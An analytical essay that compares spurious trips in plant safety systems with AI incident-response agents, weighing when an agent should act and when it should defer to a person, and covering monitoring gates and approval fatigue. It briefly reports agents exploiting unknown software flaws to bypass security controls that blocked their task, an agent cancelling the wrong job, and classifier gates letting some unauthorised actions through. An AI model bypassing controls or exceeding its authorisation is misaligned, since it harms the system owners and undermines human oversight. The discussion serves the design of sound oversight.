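# When an AI agent should act and when it should defer: what spurious trips in process safety can teach

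## Two errors of automatic protection, in plants and in AI agents

An automatic protection is a device or program that monitors a process and intervenes, without waiting for a person, when the process becomes dangerous. It can fail to act when it should, or act when it doesn't need to. Engineers who design shutdown systems for refineries, chemical plants and gas pipelines have dealt with both errors for many years and have names, formulas and limits for them. Software companies now sell AI agents that do comparable work on computer systems. These agents investigate alarms and may restart a server or disconnect a machine from the network. Whoever deploys one has to decide which of these things it may do by itself and when it should defer to a person.

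### One safety function, step by step

Suppose a vessel holds gas under pressure and is fed through a pipe with a valve. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure within its normal range. If that system fails, the pressure climbs through a series of levels set out in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017). At the first level, an alarm sounds and an operator should act. At the next, the trip level, a separate system shuts the process down automatically. Above that, only mechanical protection remains, such as a relief valve.

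Engineers call the automatic step a safety instrumented function, or SIF. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes three parts: a sensor, a logic unit (or "logic solver") and a final element, commonly a valve. On the vessel, the sensor is a pressure transmitter, which sends its reading to the logic unit. The logic unit compares the reading with a setpoint, the value at which the function fires, which is 48 bar in a worked example in Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020). When the reading reaches the setpoint, the logic unit cuts the power to a small electrically operated valve. In the arrangement in Rockwell Automation's *SIL 2 Safety Function* (2024), the loss of power vents the air from the actuator that holds the main valve in position, and the main valve moves to its fail-safe position. On the vessel, that position is closed, so the inflow stops.

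The main valve therefore needs power to stay open. Designers choose this so that a cut cable or a dead power supply closes the valve instead of leaving the vessel unprotected. But each such fault also stops the plant, even if the pressure was normal. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* develops formulas for how often that happens.

### Demands, trips and the "safe" failure

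A demand is a real condition that requires the protective action. Here, the demand is gas pressure that has actually reached 48 bar. A trip is the protective action itself, and a spurious trip is a trip without a demand. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) distinguish the spurious trip of a whole SIF from the spurious operation of one element and the spurious shutdown of the process, since one does not always lead to the next.

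Broken equipment is only one cause of spurious trips. In their lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand also count false demands, such as sunlight that a flame detector registers as a fire, or a real flame from a welder at work. Some designers also set the system to trip whenever it detects a dangerous fault in itself.

The safe state is the condition into which a trip puts the process. The main standard for these systems, IEC 61511 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), requires designers to define the safe state of each SIF in advance. For the vessel, it is "inlet valve closed". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009), an identical reprint of the first edition, cautions that some processes have a safe state only as long as something keeps controlling them. IEC (2016) has since replaced that edition with a second.

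Both IEC 61511 and its parent standard, IEC 61508, classify a fault that causes a spurious trip as a *safe failure*. A dangerous failure, such as the valve sticking open, could leave the protection unable to work when a demand arrives. A safe failure instead moves the process towards the state that the protection is meant to reach. If the inlet valve closes for no reason, for example, the vessel will not burst from overfilling. "Safe" therefore refers only to the hazard that the SIF guards against, not to the other effects of a shutdown. OREDA, a collection of reliability data from the oil and gas industry, classifies spurious activation as a *critical* failure because it interrupts production. IEC 61511 itself requires designers to state a maximum spurious trip rate for each SIF, though according to Ye many safety engineers ignore this requirement.

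### How engineers measure the two errors

The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that the protection does not act when a demand occurs. It matters because a broken protection of this kind does no harm by itself. Harm needs a second event, a demand, to arrive while the protection is out of order, and a valve that has stuck open gives no sign of it until someone tests the valve or the pressure rises. For a SIF with a single channel, the general formula that Ye gives reduces to

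PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nothing reveals and T is the time between tests. The division by two is there because a hidden fault has, on average, lain undiscovered for half the interval. A valve that fails in this way once in fifty years, with a test every year, has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01.

IEC sorts safety instrumented functions into four safety integrity levels by their average probability of failure on demand. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, so a Level 1 function makes the hazardous event 10 to 100 times less frequent. Each further level is ten times stricter. Level 4 goes down to 0.00001, and IEC advises designers to avoid needing Level 4 because such a low probability is hard to reach and harder to maintain.

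The spurious trip rate, or STR, is the expected number of spurious trips per unit of time. The STR of a SIF is the sum of the rates of its sensors, logic unit and valves. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the trips as random events at a constant rate, so a SIF with an STR of 0.1 per year should trip spuriously about once every ten years.

PFD is a probability per demand, while STR is a frequency, so comparing them requires knowing how often demands occur. If the vessel meets one demand in ten years, then with the PFD and STR just given, the protection misses a demand about once in a thousand years and trips spuriously about once in ten. Although the protection works 99 times in 100 when it is needed, the operators will see about as many false shutdowns as genuine ones.

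### What an incident-response agent does

An incident-response agent is an AI system that investigates alarms in running computer systems and can act on them. When an alarm arrives, the agent in AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* reads metrics (measurements such as memory use), logs, traces (records of a request's path through the system), recent code changes and deployment history. It then names a root cause and proposes a fix.

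Microsoft gives an example for its Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production server. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, that there was no recent deployment, and that a note describes a similar case solved by a restart. It recommends a restart, carries it out after an engineer approves, and confirms that memory use has fallen to 42%.

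A restart is the mildest of the usual actions. An agent may also roll back to the previous version of the software, or fail over, which means switching traffic to a standby system. In a security incident, it may isolate a host by cutting the machine off from the network, or revoke a credential by cancelling a password or key that an attacker may hold. The Azure agent can run almost any command that an engineer with the same permissions could, except deletions and commands that touch the store of secret keys. Microsoft Defender, a security product, goes further by isolating devices and disabling user accounts during an attack without asking first, though Microsoft says that security staff can undo every such action.

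Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their agent handles thousands of production alerts a day and solved every case in SREGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and repair faults in live systems.

An agent can defer in two ways. The first is to ask for approval. The Azure agent does this in Review mode, where it posts a proposal with Approve and Deny buttons and waits. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but new incident response plans default to Autonomous. AWS says that customers using the current version of Amazon's agent define in advance which actions it can take and approve those actions before they run.

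In the second form, the agent hands the case to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Less than fourteen minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis, the alternative explanations it had ruled out, and a recommended next step on the ticket. The on-call engineer read it and typed a one-sentence decision.

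Either form makes a person part of the protection, and plant engineers treat that person as a component that can fail. Where a safety system relies on human action, IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the operator's availability and reliability and to include both in the calculation.

### The payments database

Suppose an agent watches the payments database of an online shop. The shop keeps a primary copy, which takes every payment, and a standby, which receives each change a moment later. The agent reads response times, error counts, the delay between the two copies and the list of recent software releases. It can fail over, which makes the standby the primary and sends all traffic to it. Agents already do most of this. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an agent that Microsoft uses in production to troubleshoot cloud databases, with a map of problems and remedies extracted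 from more than 1,300 past incidents. Its database queries are read-only, but the Azure agent can also change the database services it manages, including PostgreSQL and Azure SQL, according to Microsoft.

One evening, response times triple. If the primary's disk is failing, this is a demand, and an agent that attributes the slowness to evening shoppers and waits makes the error of *missed intervention*. Acting only after the disk has died is the same error. If the cause is a large accounting report that will finish in four minutes, there is no demand, and failing over is a *needless intervention*.

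### Two ways of drawing the comparison

In the most direct comparison, the agent is the protection system, the payment service is the process, a failing primary is the demand, and the failover is the trip. A needless intervention corresponds to a spurious trip, and a missed intervention to a failure on demand.

Still, figures for AI agents are rarely given in the units used for plants. Microsoft states a confidence of 99% or higher for Defender's containment actions, by which it means precision, so at least 99 of every 100 containments should hit a real attack. This limits the share of interventions that are needless, but it does not show how often needless interventions happen or how many attacks Defender left alone. A product could reach 99% by acting only in the most obvious cases.

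The comparison also applies to the gates that many companies put around an agent to check each action before it runs. Here the gate is the protection and the agent's activity is the process. A demand is a dangerous action the agent is about to take. A trip stops the agent to ask a person, and the safe state is the agent waiting for an answer. Review mode is the crudest such gate because it trips on every infrastructure change.

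Under this second comparison the two errors change places, as two cases from the payments database show.

| Event | The agent is the protection | The gate is the protection |
|---|---|---|
| The primary is healthy, and the agent fails over without asking | Spurious trip | Failure on demand |
| The primary is failing, and the gate holds back the failover until a person answers, too late | Failure on demand | Spurious trip |

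In doubtful cases, a rule such as "spurious trips are the safe kind of failure" favours failing over when applied to the agent, but stopping to ask when applied to the gate.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model, the gate, checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both of the gate's error rates. In 10,000 real actions by the agent at the company, the gate blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it let 17% through. That 17% corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.17, too high for even the lowest safety integrity level, though it is based on about nine cases. The 0.4% is a share of actions, so converting it to a spurious trip rate (STR) requires knowing how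 many harmless actions the agent takes in a given time. At a thousand a day, the gate would make four needless stops daily.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer route, and the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task where one approval request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than an engineer with a live payments database. The result still counts against any design that treats "ask a person" as a safe state without checking what the person does next.

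### Wrong action

An agent can make a third error, the *wrong action*, in which it correctly judges that something needs doing but chooses a harmful or useless remedy. Suppose the payments database has slowed down because a new software release floods it with badly written queries. The remedy is to roll back the release. If the agent fails over to the standby instead, the same queries will slow that down too. Or suppose the disk really is failing, but the standby stopped receiving changes an hour ago. Failing over then loses an hour of payments.

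The SIF on the vessel has almost no room for this error, since its only response is to close the valve. Its designers chose that response long before any demand, with time to study the consequences. The problem can still arise in a limited form when several functions act together. Two units that can each vent safely to the same flare, the stack where a plant burns off gas, may overload it if they vent at once. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to identify, at the design stage, combinations of individually safe states that create a new hazard.

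An agent chooses its remedy during the incident, which vendors present as its advantage over a fixed script. Microsoft points out that the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and to extra capacity in another. This freedom also leads to wrong actions. Rachleff and colleagues recall that until the past year agents were too quick to declare that they had the answer, and attempted large code changes where a simple rollback would have worked. An agent can also choose the wrong target. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

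PFD and STR do not capture such cases. If the agent fails over while a bad release is overloading the database, it has responded to a real demand, so the failover counts as a success when only missed and needless interventions are tallied.

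## The case for letting the agent act first

Most companies that run online services keep an on-call rotation, in which engineers take turns answering alarms at any hour. Boris Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that an AI agent should answer first. The agent would investigate every alarm, fix what it can, and page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company, polylane, on this idea.

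### Tane's argument

Engineers' attention is scarce, so companies set alarm thresholds high enough to let them sleep. Even so, many of the alerts that page an engineer turn out to require no action. Tane describes one that interrupts a Saturday dinner. The engineer opens four dashboards, compares them with the list of recent releases, decides that the alert is probably nothing and returns to the meal. Until recently, only a person could read the data and conclude that there was no emergency.

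If an agent can do the investigating, the reason for high thresholds disappears. Tane would run thousands of lightweight checks, including checks for weak signals that companies now ignore, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times. In plant terms, he wants to lower the setpoint, which normally means fewer missed interventions and more spurious trips. Tane avoids the spurious trips because his agent responds to a false alarm by closing it and recording why, which takes only some computing time. This works for investigations, but not for an action such as a failover, which can interrupt payments whether or not the primary was failing.

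Tane complains mainly about engineers' hours and about how slowly companies can release software when agents write most of the code but people still trace the faults. He says little about harm that grows by the minute, though such harm strengthens the case. HockeyStack, a software company, describes a fault that took two hours and fifteen minutes to resolve, although the fix was four lines of code and took five minutes to write up once the engineer knew the cause. LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) likewise attributes slow responses at night to piecing evidence together by hand.

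Suppose the primary copy of the payments database really is failing, and the shop loses 50 payments a minute. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to wake up, log in and approve the failover that the agent has proposed, the shop loses 1,000 payments. A rule that the agent must always ask protects the shop against needless failovers. That protection may be worth the lost payments, but a shop that adopts the rule is choosing to accept those losses when a failure is real.

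Tane's own design is more cautious than his title. When the agent finds a repair, his loop ends in "automation or pull request". Tane wants investigations to end in a pull request, a proposed code change that the engineer only has to accept or reject. This suits a fault that can wait until morning, but a failing disk at 3 a.m. needs a failover within minutes. The argument from delay therefore depends on the automation option, which Tane hardly describes.

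### What companies run in late 2026

LaunchDarkly, a company that sells tools for controlling software releases, has built a loop much like Tane's. Salem (2026), in *Stories from the Factory Floor*, describes three agents that pass work to each other through tickets:

- The triage agent reads the alert, the logs and the state of recent releases. If it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real and that something can be done, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket.
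- The validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the case to a person.
- The implementation agent makes the approved change, opens a pull request and asks the engineer on call to review it.

Getting the agents to hand work over reliably was harder than getting any one of them to do its job. In the first version, an emoji on a chat message was supposed to start the next agent, but sometimes the trigger didn't fire and the chain stalled without leaving a record. There was also a risk of duplicate work, because five alerts about one error would have produced five nearly identical pull requests. The agents now give each failure a key, built from stable details such as the service and the type of error, and look for existing work under that key.

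The keys could have caused missed interventions. Salem considered filing cases an agent could not finish under "Won't Fix", the label for work a person has declined. The system would then have treated the next alert about the same fault as already declined and suppressed it. LaunchDarkly now keeps those cases in a separate "Waiting" column.

At Anthropic, an agent responds first when the system that builds and tests the company's software fails. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, it posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening, about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent traced this to a feature flag (a switch that turns a piece of software on or off) that someone had turned on that morning. It judged that turning the flag off would be safe, a person turned it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the tests were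 running again. Most of its repairs are pull requests for an engineer to review. A separate agent does act without being asked. It releases new features to a small share of traffic, then widens or narrows the release based on what it observes.

In December 2026, at Amazon's re:Invent conference, the start-up NeuBird launched a product that uses an agent as incident commander, the role of coordinating everyone working on an outage. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that some customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day, and that one kept a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. The article is based on an interview with NeuBird's president, so it is evidence of what one vendor is selling rather than of a change across the industry. The president also says that an agent can cut the rollout of a security patch from a week to seconds,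 subject to customers' own "approvals and gates". If a person has to approve the patch, the rollout still has to wait for that approval.

### What the cloud vendors' agents may change

Amazon's Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) could not change anything in a customer's systems until 25 August 2026. It now proposes an exact operation, identifies the resource it would change, lists the steps for undoing the change, and waits for approval. After approval, it receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation.

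In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested this on two staged faults. In the first, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. In the second, Takayama had deleted a firewall rule, which cut off a database. The agent's plan included restoring the rule, but the agent could not do it because AWS had not listed that operation as a supported action. The agent also refuses to delete resources or change the limits on its own permissions, even if a person approves.

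Google's agent acts only with the user's explicit authorisation, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist*. An alert can start a background investigation, but Google Cloud's documentation describes the result as a likely cause and recommended next steps. *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook* (Lee, 2026) summarises how two Google engineers use a similar agent. It can read widely, but a person approves every production change.

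Microsoft allows more, since customers can let the Azure agent change infrastructure without approval. Microsoft advises them to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous only for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve them. But a run of approvals is weak evidence if people approve out of habit, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

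The Microsoft engineers who build the Azure agent describe a stricter rule for production, under which the agent reads freely, waits for approval before any change and cannot delete anything. They consider this safe but too blunt, because if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still running the system "one click at a time". The team is building a separate guard that would score each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is. Low-risk actions would then go ahead without approval.

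### How well agents repair

Agents now do well at repairing faults under test conditions. Rachleff and colleagues report a perfect SREGym score, which is evidence against the old objection that agents can explain an outage but not end it. But the score gives little information about needless interventions, because those happen when there is no fault to repair.

There is less evidence from daily use. Salem doesn't say how many of LaunchDarkly's automatic pull requests engineers accept. AWS reports that for nine Amazon Ads teams in April and May 2026, investigation time fell by 58% and the mean time to resolve an incident improved by 33%. During those months, Amazon's agent could investigate but not act.

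If both figures cover the same incidents and no other step became faster, investigation used to take about 57% of the total time (0.33 / 0.58). The other steps, such as deciding, repairing and checking, took 43%. With the agent, the total falls to 67% of what it was, so those other steps make up almost two-thirds of it. This supports Tane, because once diagnosis is quick, most of the remaining delay comes from work the agent does not do. The figures do not show how much of that delay is spent waiting for a person.

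AWS has published a design that would remove most of it. An alarm starts the investigation, and a second agent writes the repair and opens a pull request. The only human step is approval, after which the new code goes live.

### Automatic containment of attacks

Acting without approval is already an ordinary feature of security products. Microsoft Defender combines signals from email, user accounts, devices and applications, and works out which of them belong to one attack. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls and cuts them off.

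Defender can do this to a machine in two ways. If it *contains* the machine, other machines on the network block communication with it. If it *isolates* the machine, the machine loses its outside connections, except those to security services. Isolation requires the machine to be online. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* notes that if a laptop stays offline for three days, Defender stops trying and an administrator has to give the order again.

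Microsoft applies its 99% precision threshold to isolation too. LaunchDarkly's triage agent needs only medium confidence, which makes sense because its mistakes are proposals that someone can reject.

Automatic isolation currently covers only workstations, not servers. Customers can also keep chosen services reachable on an isolated machine or exempt particular network addresses from containment. Microsoft advises against exempting anything because each exemption weakens the protection.

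Containment also applies to critical machines, such as domain controllers, which check logins across a company's network. Microsoft argues that automatic action suits these machines well because fewer harmless events occur on them, so a detection is more likely to be real. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90 of 100 attacks and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events. Among a million harmless events, it raises 10 false alarms, so 90% of its detections are real. If there are only 100,000 harmless events, it raises one false alarm, and about 99% of its detections are real.

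A mistake on a domain controller does more damage than one on a laptop, however, because it could stop a whole company from logging in. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*, Defender addresses this by keeping compromised critical machines running while protecting them from further damage.

The reason for letting the agent act first is speed. Microsoft says Defender disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average. Anthropic's agent, which works on a different kind of problem, typically takes 14 minutes to post its first analysis, and waiting for a person to approve a response would add to that. Google also cites faster attacks as a reason for its security agent, but it leaves "critical, high-impact actions" to analysts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

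Containment is good evidence for letting an agent act first when the possible actions are few, staff can undo them, and someone has measured how often they target a real attack. An incident-response agent chooses among far more actions, and a precision figure for isolating laptops does not apply to restarting servers or failing over databases.

### Hochstein's reply

A day after Tane's essay, Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied with *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein treats an agent on call as control automation, because operating software means taking actions that keep a system healthy. According to Ashby's law, a controller has to be complex enough to handle the range of conditions it faces. AI agents are complex enough to deal with many kinds of incident, but the same complexity makes them hard to predict. Hochstein thinks unexpected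 behaviour by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example.

Hochstein's recent example is a pair of security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to bypass security controls that blocked their task. A human colleague who did this would seem unreasonable, and people can usually predict what the colleagues they know will do. Hochstein expects more capable models to be harder to predict.

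Hochstein accepts that some teams will do as Tane proposes and that their agents will often succeed, but worries about the incidents an agent cannot handle. Tane expects the agent to recognise such an incident and page someone, whereas Hochstein expects that one day it will attempt a repair instead, make the problem worse and try again. An engineer who joins then has to understand the original fault and everything the agent has done since, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, shares Tane's aim of resolving incidents before anyone is paged. It also expects people to matter most where agents fail, and wants them to practise beforehand.

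One way Tane's side could answer Hochstein is to limit the agent to opening pull requests, so that it cannot make an outage worse before a person has agreed to the change. But waiting for approval gives up the speed that a dying disk requires. For the same incident, Tane therefore cannot give this answer and also claim that automation avoids delay.

A second answer is to limit repeated attempts. In LaunchDarkly's loop, a fault that returns after a repair goes to a person. The same rule for live actions would stop an agent from failing over repeatedly and bring the engineer in after one failed repair instead of five, though it would not prevent the damage from the first repair.

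Amazon offers another approach in AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents cannot break them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). AWS presents this as an alternative to having people review critical decisions. For the payments database, a rule might forbid any failover to a standby that is more than ten seconds behind. That would prevent the failover that loses the shop an hour of payments, but not a needless failover to an up-to-date standby, because that breaks no rule.

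Tane's side can also argue that agents should be compared with the engineers they would replace, who also make bad repairs when they are tired. Hochstein does not estimate how often agents would make an incident worse. Even if the predicted incident happened, agents could still do less harm over a year than those engineers.

Settling that would require counting the incidents that agents repair and those they worsen. Tane suggests a trial that any team can start within a week. The team gives an agent read access, points it at the noisiest alert, and counts over two weeks how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a reasonable test of diagnosis on routine alarms, but the agent makes no repairs during it, and an alert that fires all the time is unlikely to produce the kind of unfamiliar incident that worries Hochstein.

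## The case for leaving the decision to a person

Tane suggests read-only access as a two-week trial. Some teams keep that arrangement permanently, so the agent investigates and a person decides what to change. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should work alongside people before they work alone, because people can catch an agent's false statements, clarify vague requests, and take responsibility for the outcome, which an agent cannot do under existing law.

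All three reasons for leaving the decision to a person, including responsibility, depend on how well the person checks. An engineer who approves a failover at 3 a.m. without understanding it takes the blame for the result but does not make it any safer.

### Agents that investigate, people who decide

The team that connects users of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to the models behind it has an agent investigate problems and leaves the decision to an engineer. In a case Somarouthu describes, one model's responses were stalling midway one Sunday morning. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity. It left the engineer to choose between escalating the case and addressing the bug.

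This agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. It inspects AWS accounts with read-only credentials, so it cannot restart or fail over anything in them. It writes to tickets and drafts new playbooks after unfamiliar incidents, but engineers review the drafts. The team does not let it make the final decision on a ticket. The agent therefore cannot make a needless intervention itself, though a wrong diagnosis could still lead an engineer to make one.

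A week earlier, an alarm had looked like a capacity shortage affecting an entire model. The agent matched every error to the group of servers that had handled the request, and found that two groups accounted for 96.5% of the errors. The other groups had none. Uneven quotas had caused the errors by exposing a hidden bug in another system. Somarouthu thinks an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident.

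In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report that showing Google's on-call engineers a likely cause shortened the average time to contain an incident by 10%. Google could compare incidents with and without the suggestion, which makes this better evidence than a before-and-after figure. A separate system that assembles the relevant graphs and past cases cut the time by about 44% for the incidents it supports, and neither system needs authority to change anything.

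Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's model Claude running, gave a talk called *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at the QCon London conference in March 2026. Palcuie's answer to whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents was "a no". Palcuie still turns to Claude before opening the monitoring dashboards, because it is far better than any engineer at gathering evidence.

On New Year's Eve, for instance, server errors were rising. Claude traced them within seconds to a crash in the image-processing software. It noticed that the failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images and that about 200 accounts were sending them. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have filed an ordinary bug without calling in the account abuse team.

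Claude does worse at identifying causes. While it writes an answer, its servers cache intermediate results so they don't have to recompute them for every new word. If a fault destroys the cache, the servers have to reprocess many prompts at once. On a graph, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together. Shown this graph, Claude repeatedly concludes that traffic has increased and recommends adding servers, when the correct remedy is to repair the cache.

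Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions now prevents it for this fault, but Palcuie expects the same confusion in other situations. New team members would believe the capacity explanation immediately, whereas Palcuie doubts it after seeing the same outage many times. A newcomer responsible for approvals would therefore have approved the wrong action.

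Anthropic uses an agent as first responder when its build-and-test system fails, but a mistake there mostly delays its own engineers, whereas Palcuie's incidents can cut off customers. Agents have also improved since March, and the Kiro agent avoided mistaking a problem for a capacity shortage by checking which servers produced the errors. If the case for leaving the decision to a person rested only on errors like Claude's, it would weaken as models improve.

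### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) make a more general argument in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action but is unsure whether its value to a person, U, is positive or negative. The robot can act at once and produce U, switch itself off and produce zero, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

The robot's only aim is to produce what the person values. Its gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

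Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action of value U. A person who always decides correctly allows every good action and stops every bad one. The gain is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking.

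Suppose the agent watching the payments database estimates a 60% chance that the disk is failing, in which case a failover would save 100 payments. Otherwise, an accounting report is causing the slowness, and a failover would lose 100 payments. Acting at once saves a net 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20 payments on average. Asking someone who is always right saves 60 on average, 40 more than acting at once, because that person allows the useful failover and stops the harmful one.

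The table shows the average gain from asking, measured in payments, when the person can make mistakes and makes them equally often in both directions. It covers this agent and one that is 95% sure that the disk is failing.

| Share of the person's decisions that are wrong | Agent 60% sure | Agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +40 | +5 |
| 5% | +35 | 0 |
| 10% | +30 | −5 |
| 40% | 0 | −35 |

When the two errors are equally bad, as they are here, asking helps only if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be alone. A person with a 10% error rate improves the hesitant agent's decisions but worsens the confident agent's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model, in which the person errs more often when little is at stake, and they also find that the less reliable the person is, the more uncertain the robot has to be before deferring makes sense.

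The table does not apply to people who approve everything, because their only mistakes are approving bad failovers. The outcome is the same as if the agent had acted alone, so asking them gains nothing. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. A person who stopped bad failovers at that rate and allowed every good one would gain the hesitant agent about 5 of the possible 40 payments.

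The game is a poor match for incidents in two ways. Nothing gets worse while the robot waits, whereas the shop may be losing payments, so any formula for when to ask has to include the harm done by waiting. And in the basic game, the person knows what the action is worth. An engineer knows that the shop wants its payments to go through, but is unsure whether the disk is failing and may have little to go on except the agent's own summary. If the agent has confused cause and effect, the engineer is likely to repeat the error, as Palcuie's newer colleagues would.

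The argument is stronger when the agent is uncertain about what people want. Suppose the standby is an hour behind and the primary is failing. The shop can accept a longer outage while engineers try to rescue the data, or resume sales and lose an hour of payments. The agent can't find the answer in a log file, so it has good reason to ask someone with the authority to choose.

### How much credit a plant may take for an operator

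Process engineers rely on a person in the same way when an operator has to act on an alarm. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out how its inspectors should judge such arrangements.

If a company claims that the alarm and the operator's response reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10, HSE classes the arrangement as a low-integrity function. A factor of 10 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. If the company claims a larger reduction, HSE treats the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, and IEC 61511 applies.

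The claim covers the whole chain, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve. If the equipment fails in 3 demands out of 100, the operator can fail in only about 7 more before the chain exceeds 10 failures. HSE does not say what reliability a company should assign to the operator. It mentions methods for estimating human error but warns that they need experts to apply them and that their users make mistakes too. The factor of 10 therefore marks where stricter rules begin and does not measure how reliable people are.

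HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* lists conditions that even low-integrity functions must meet. The people responsible must be competent. The company must specify exactly what the function does, keep control and safety functions independent where reasonably practicable, and test the function periodically for hidden dangerous faults.

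An Approve button can easily fail to meet these conditions. An engineer who sees only the agent's summary is not independent of the agent. Inattention is also a hidden fault, because careless and careful approvers give the same answers as long as every proposal is good. A company could test for it by occasionally inserting a harmless proposal that the engineer should refuse, and recording the answer.

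HSE refers inspectors to the alarm standard BS EN 62682 and to EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, for guidance on operators' response time and workload. The standard requires designers to work out what the operator should do for each alarm and how long the operator has to do it, rather than setting one response time for all alarms. On this approach, if a disk will fail in ten minutes and the engineer needs twenty to respond, the engineer's approval cannot count as protection.

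Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for one operator in normal operation, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The acceptable rate comes to fewer than 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift. Anthropic says that permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day. At 300 prompts in an eight-hour day, one arrives every 96 seconds on average. Most prompts take less thought than a plant alarm, which also makes them easy to approve without reading.

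### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. A perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3% of the commands deserved refusal, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of carelessness. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts.

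Treated as a form of protection, the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% reduces risk by a factor of about 1.2 (1 / 0.864), far below the factor of 10 at which HSE's stricter rules begin. Plant operators respond to a known alarm with a rehearsed action, so we shouldn't expect the same figure for them. But a person reviewing an agent that can propose almost any command is in a situation closer to the testers' than to the operators'.

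Anthropic sells the automatic gate it compared with these testers, and its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the gate. Users chose which mode to work in, so part of the difference may come from differences in users and tasks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include failing over a payments database.

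People respond differently when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Some must do so because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger, but they still have to read the plan to know that. A person may therefore check one proposal, presented with its evidence and likely effects, better than thirty separate commands.

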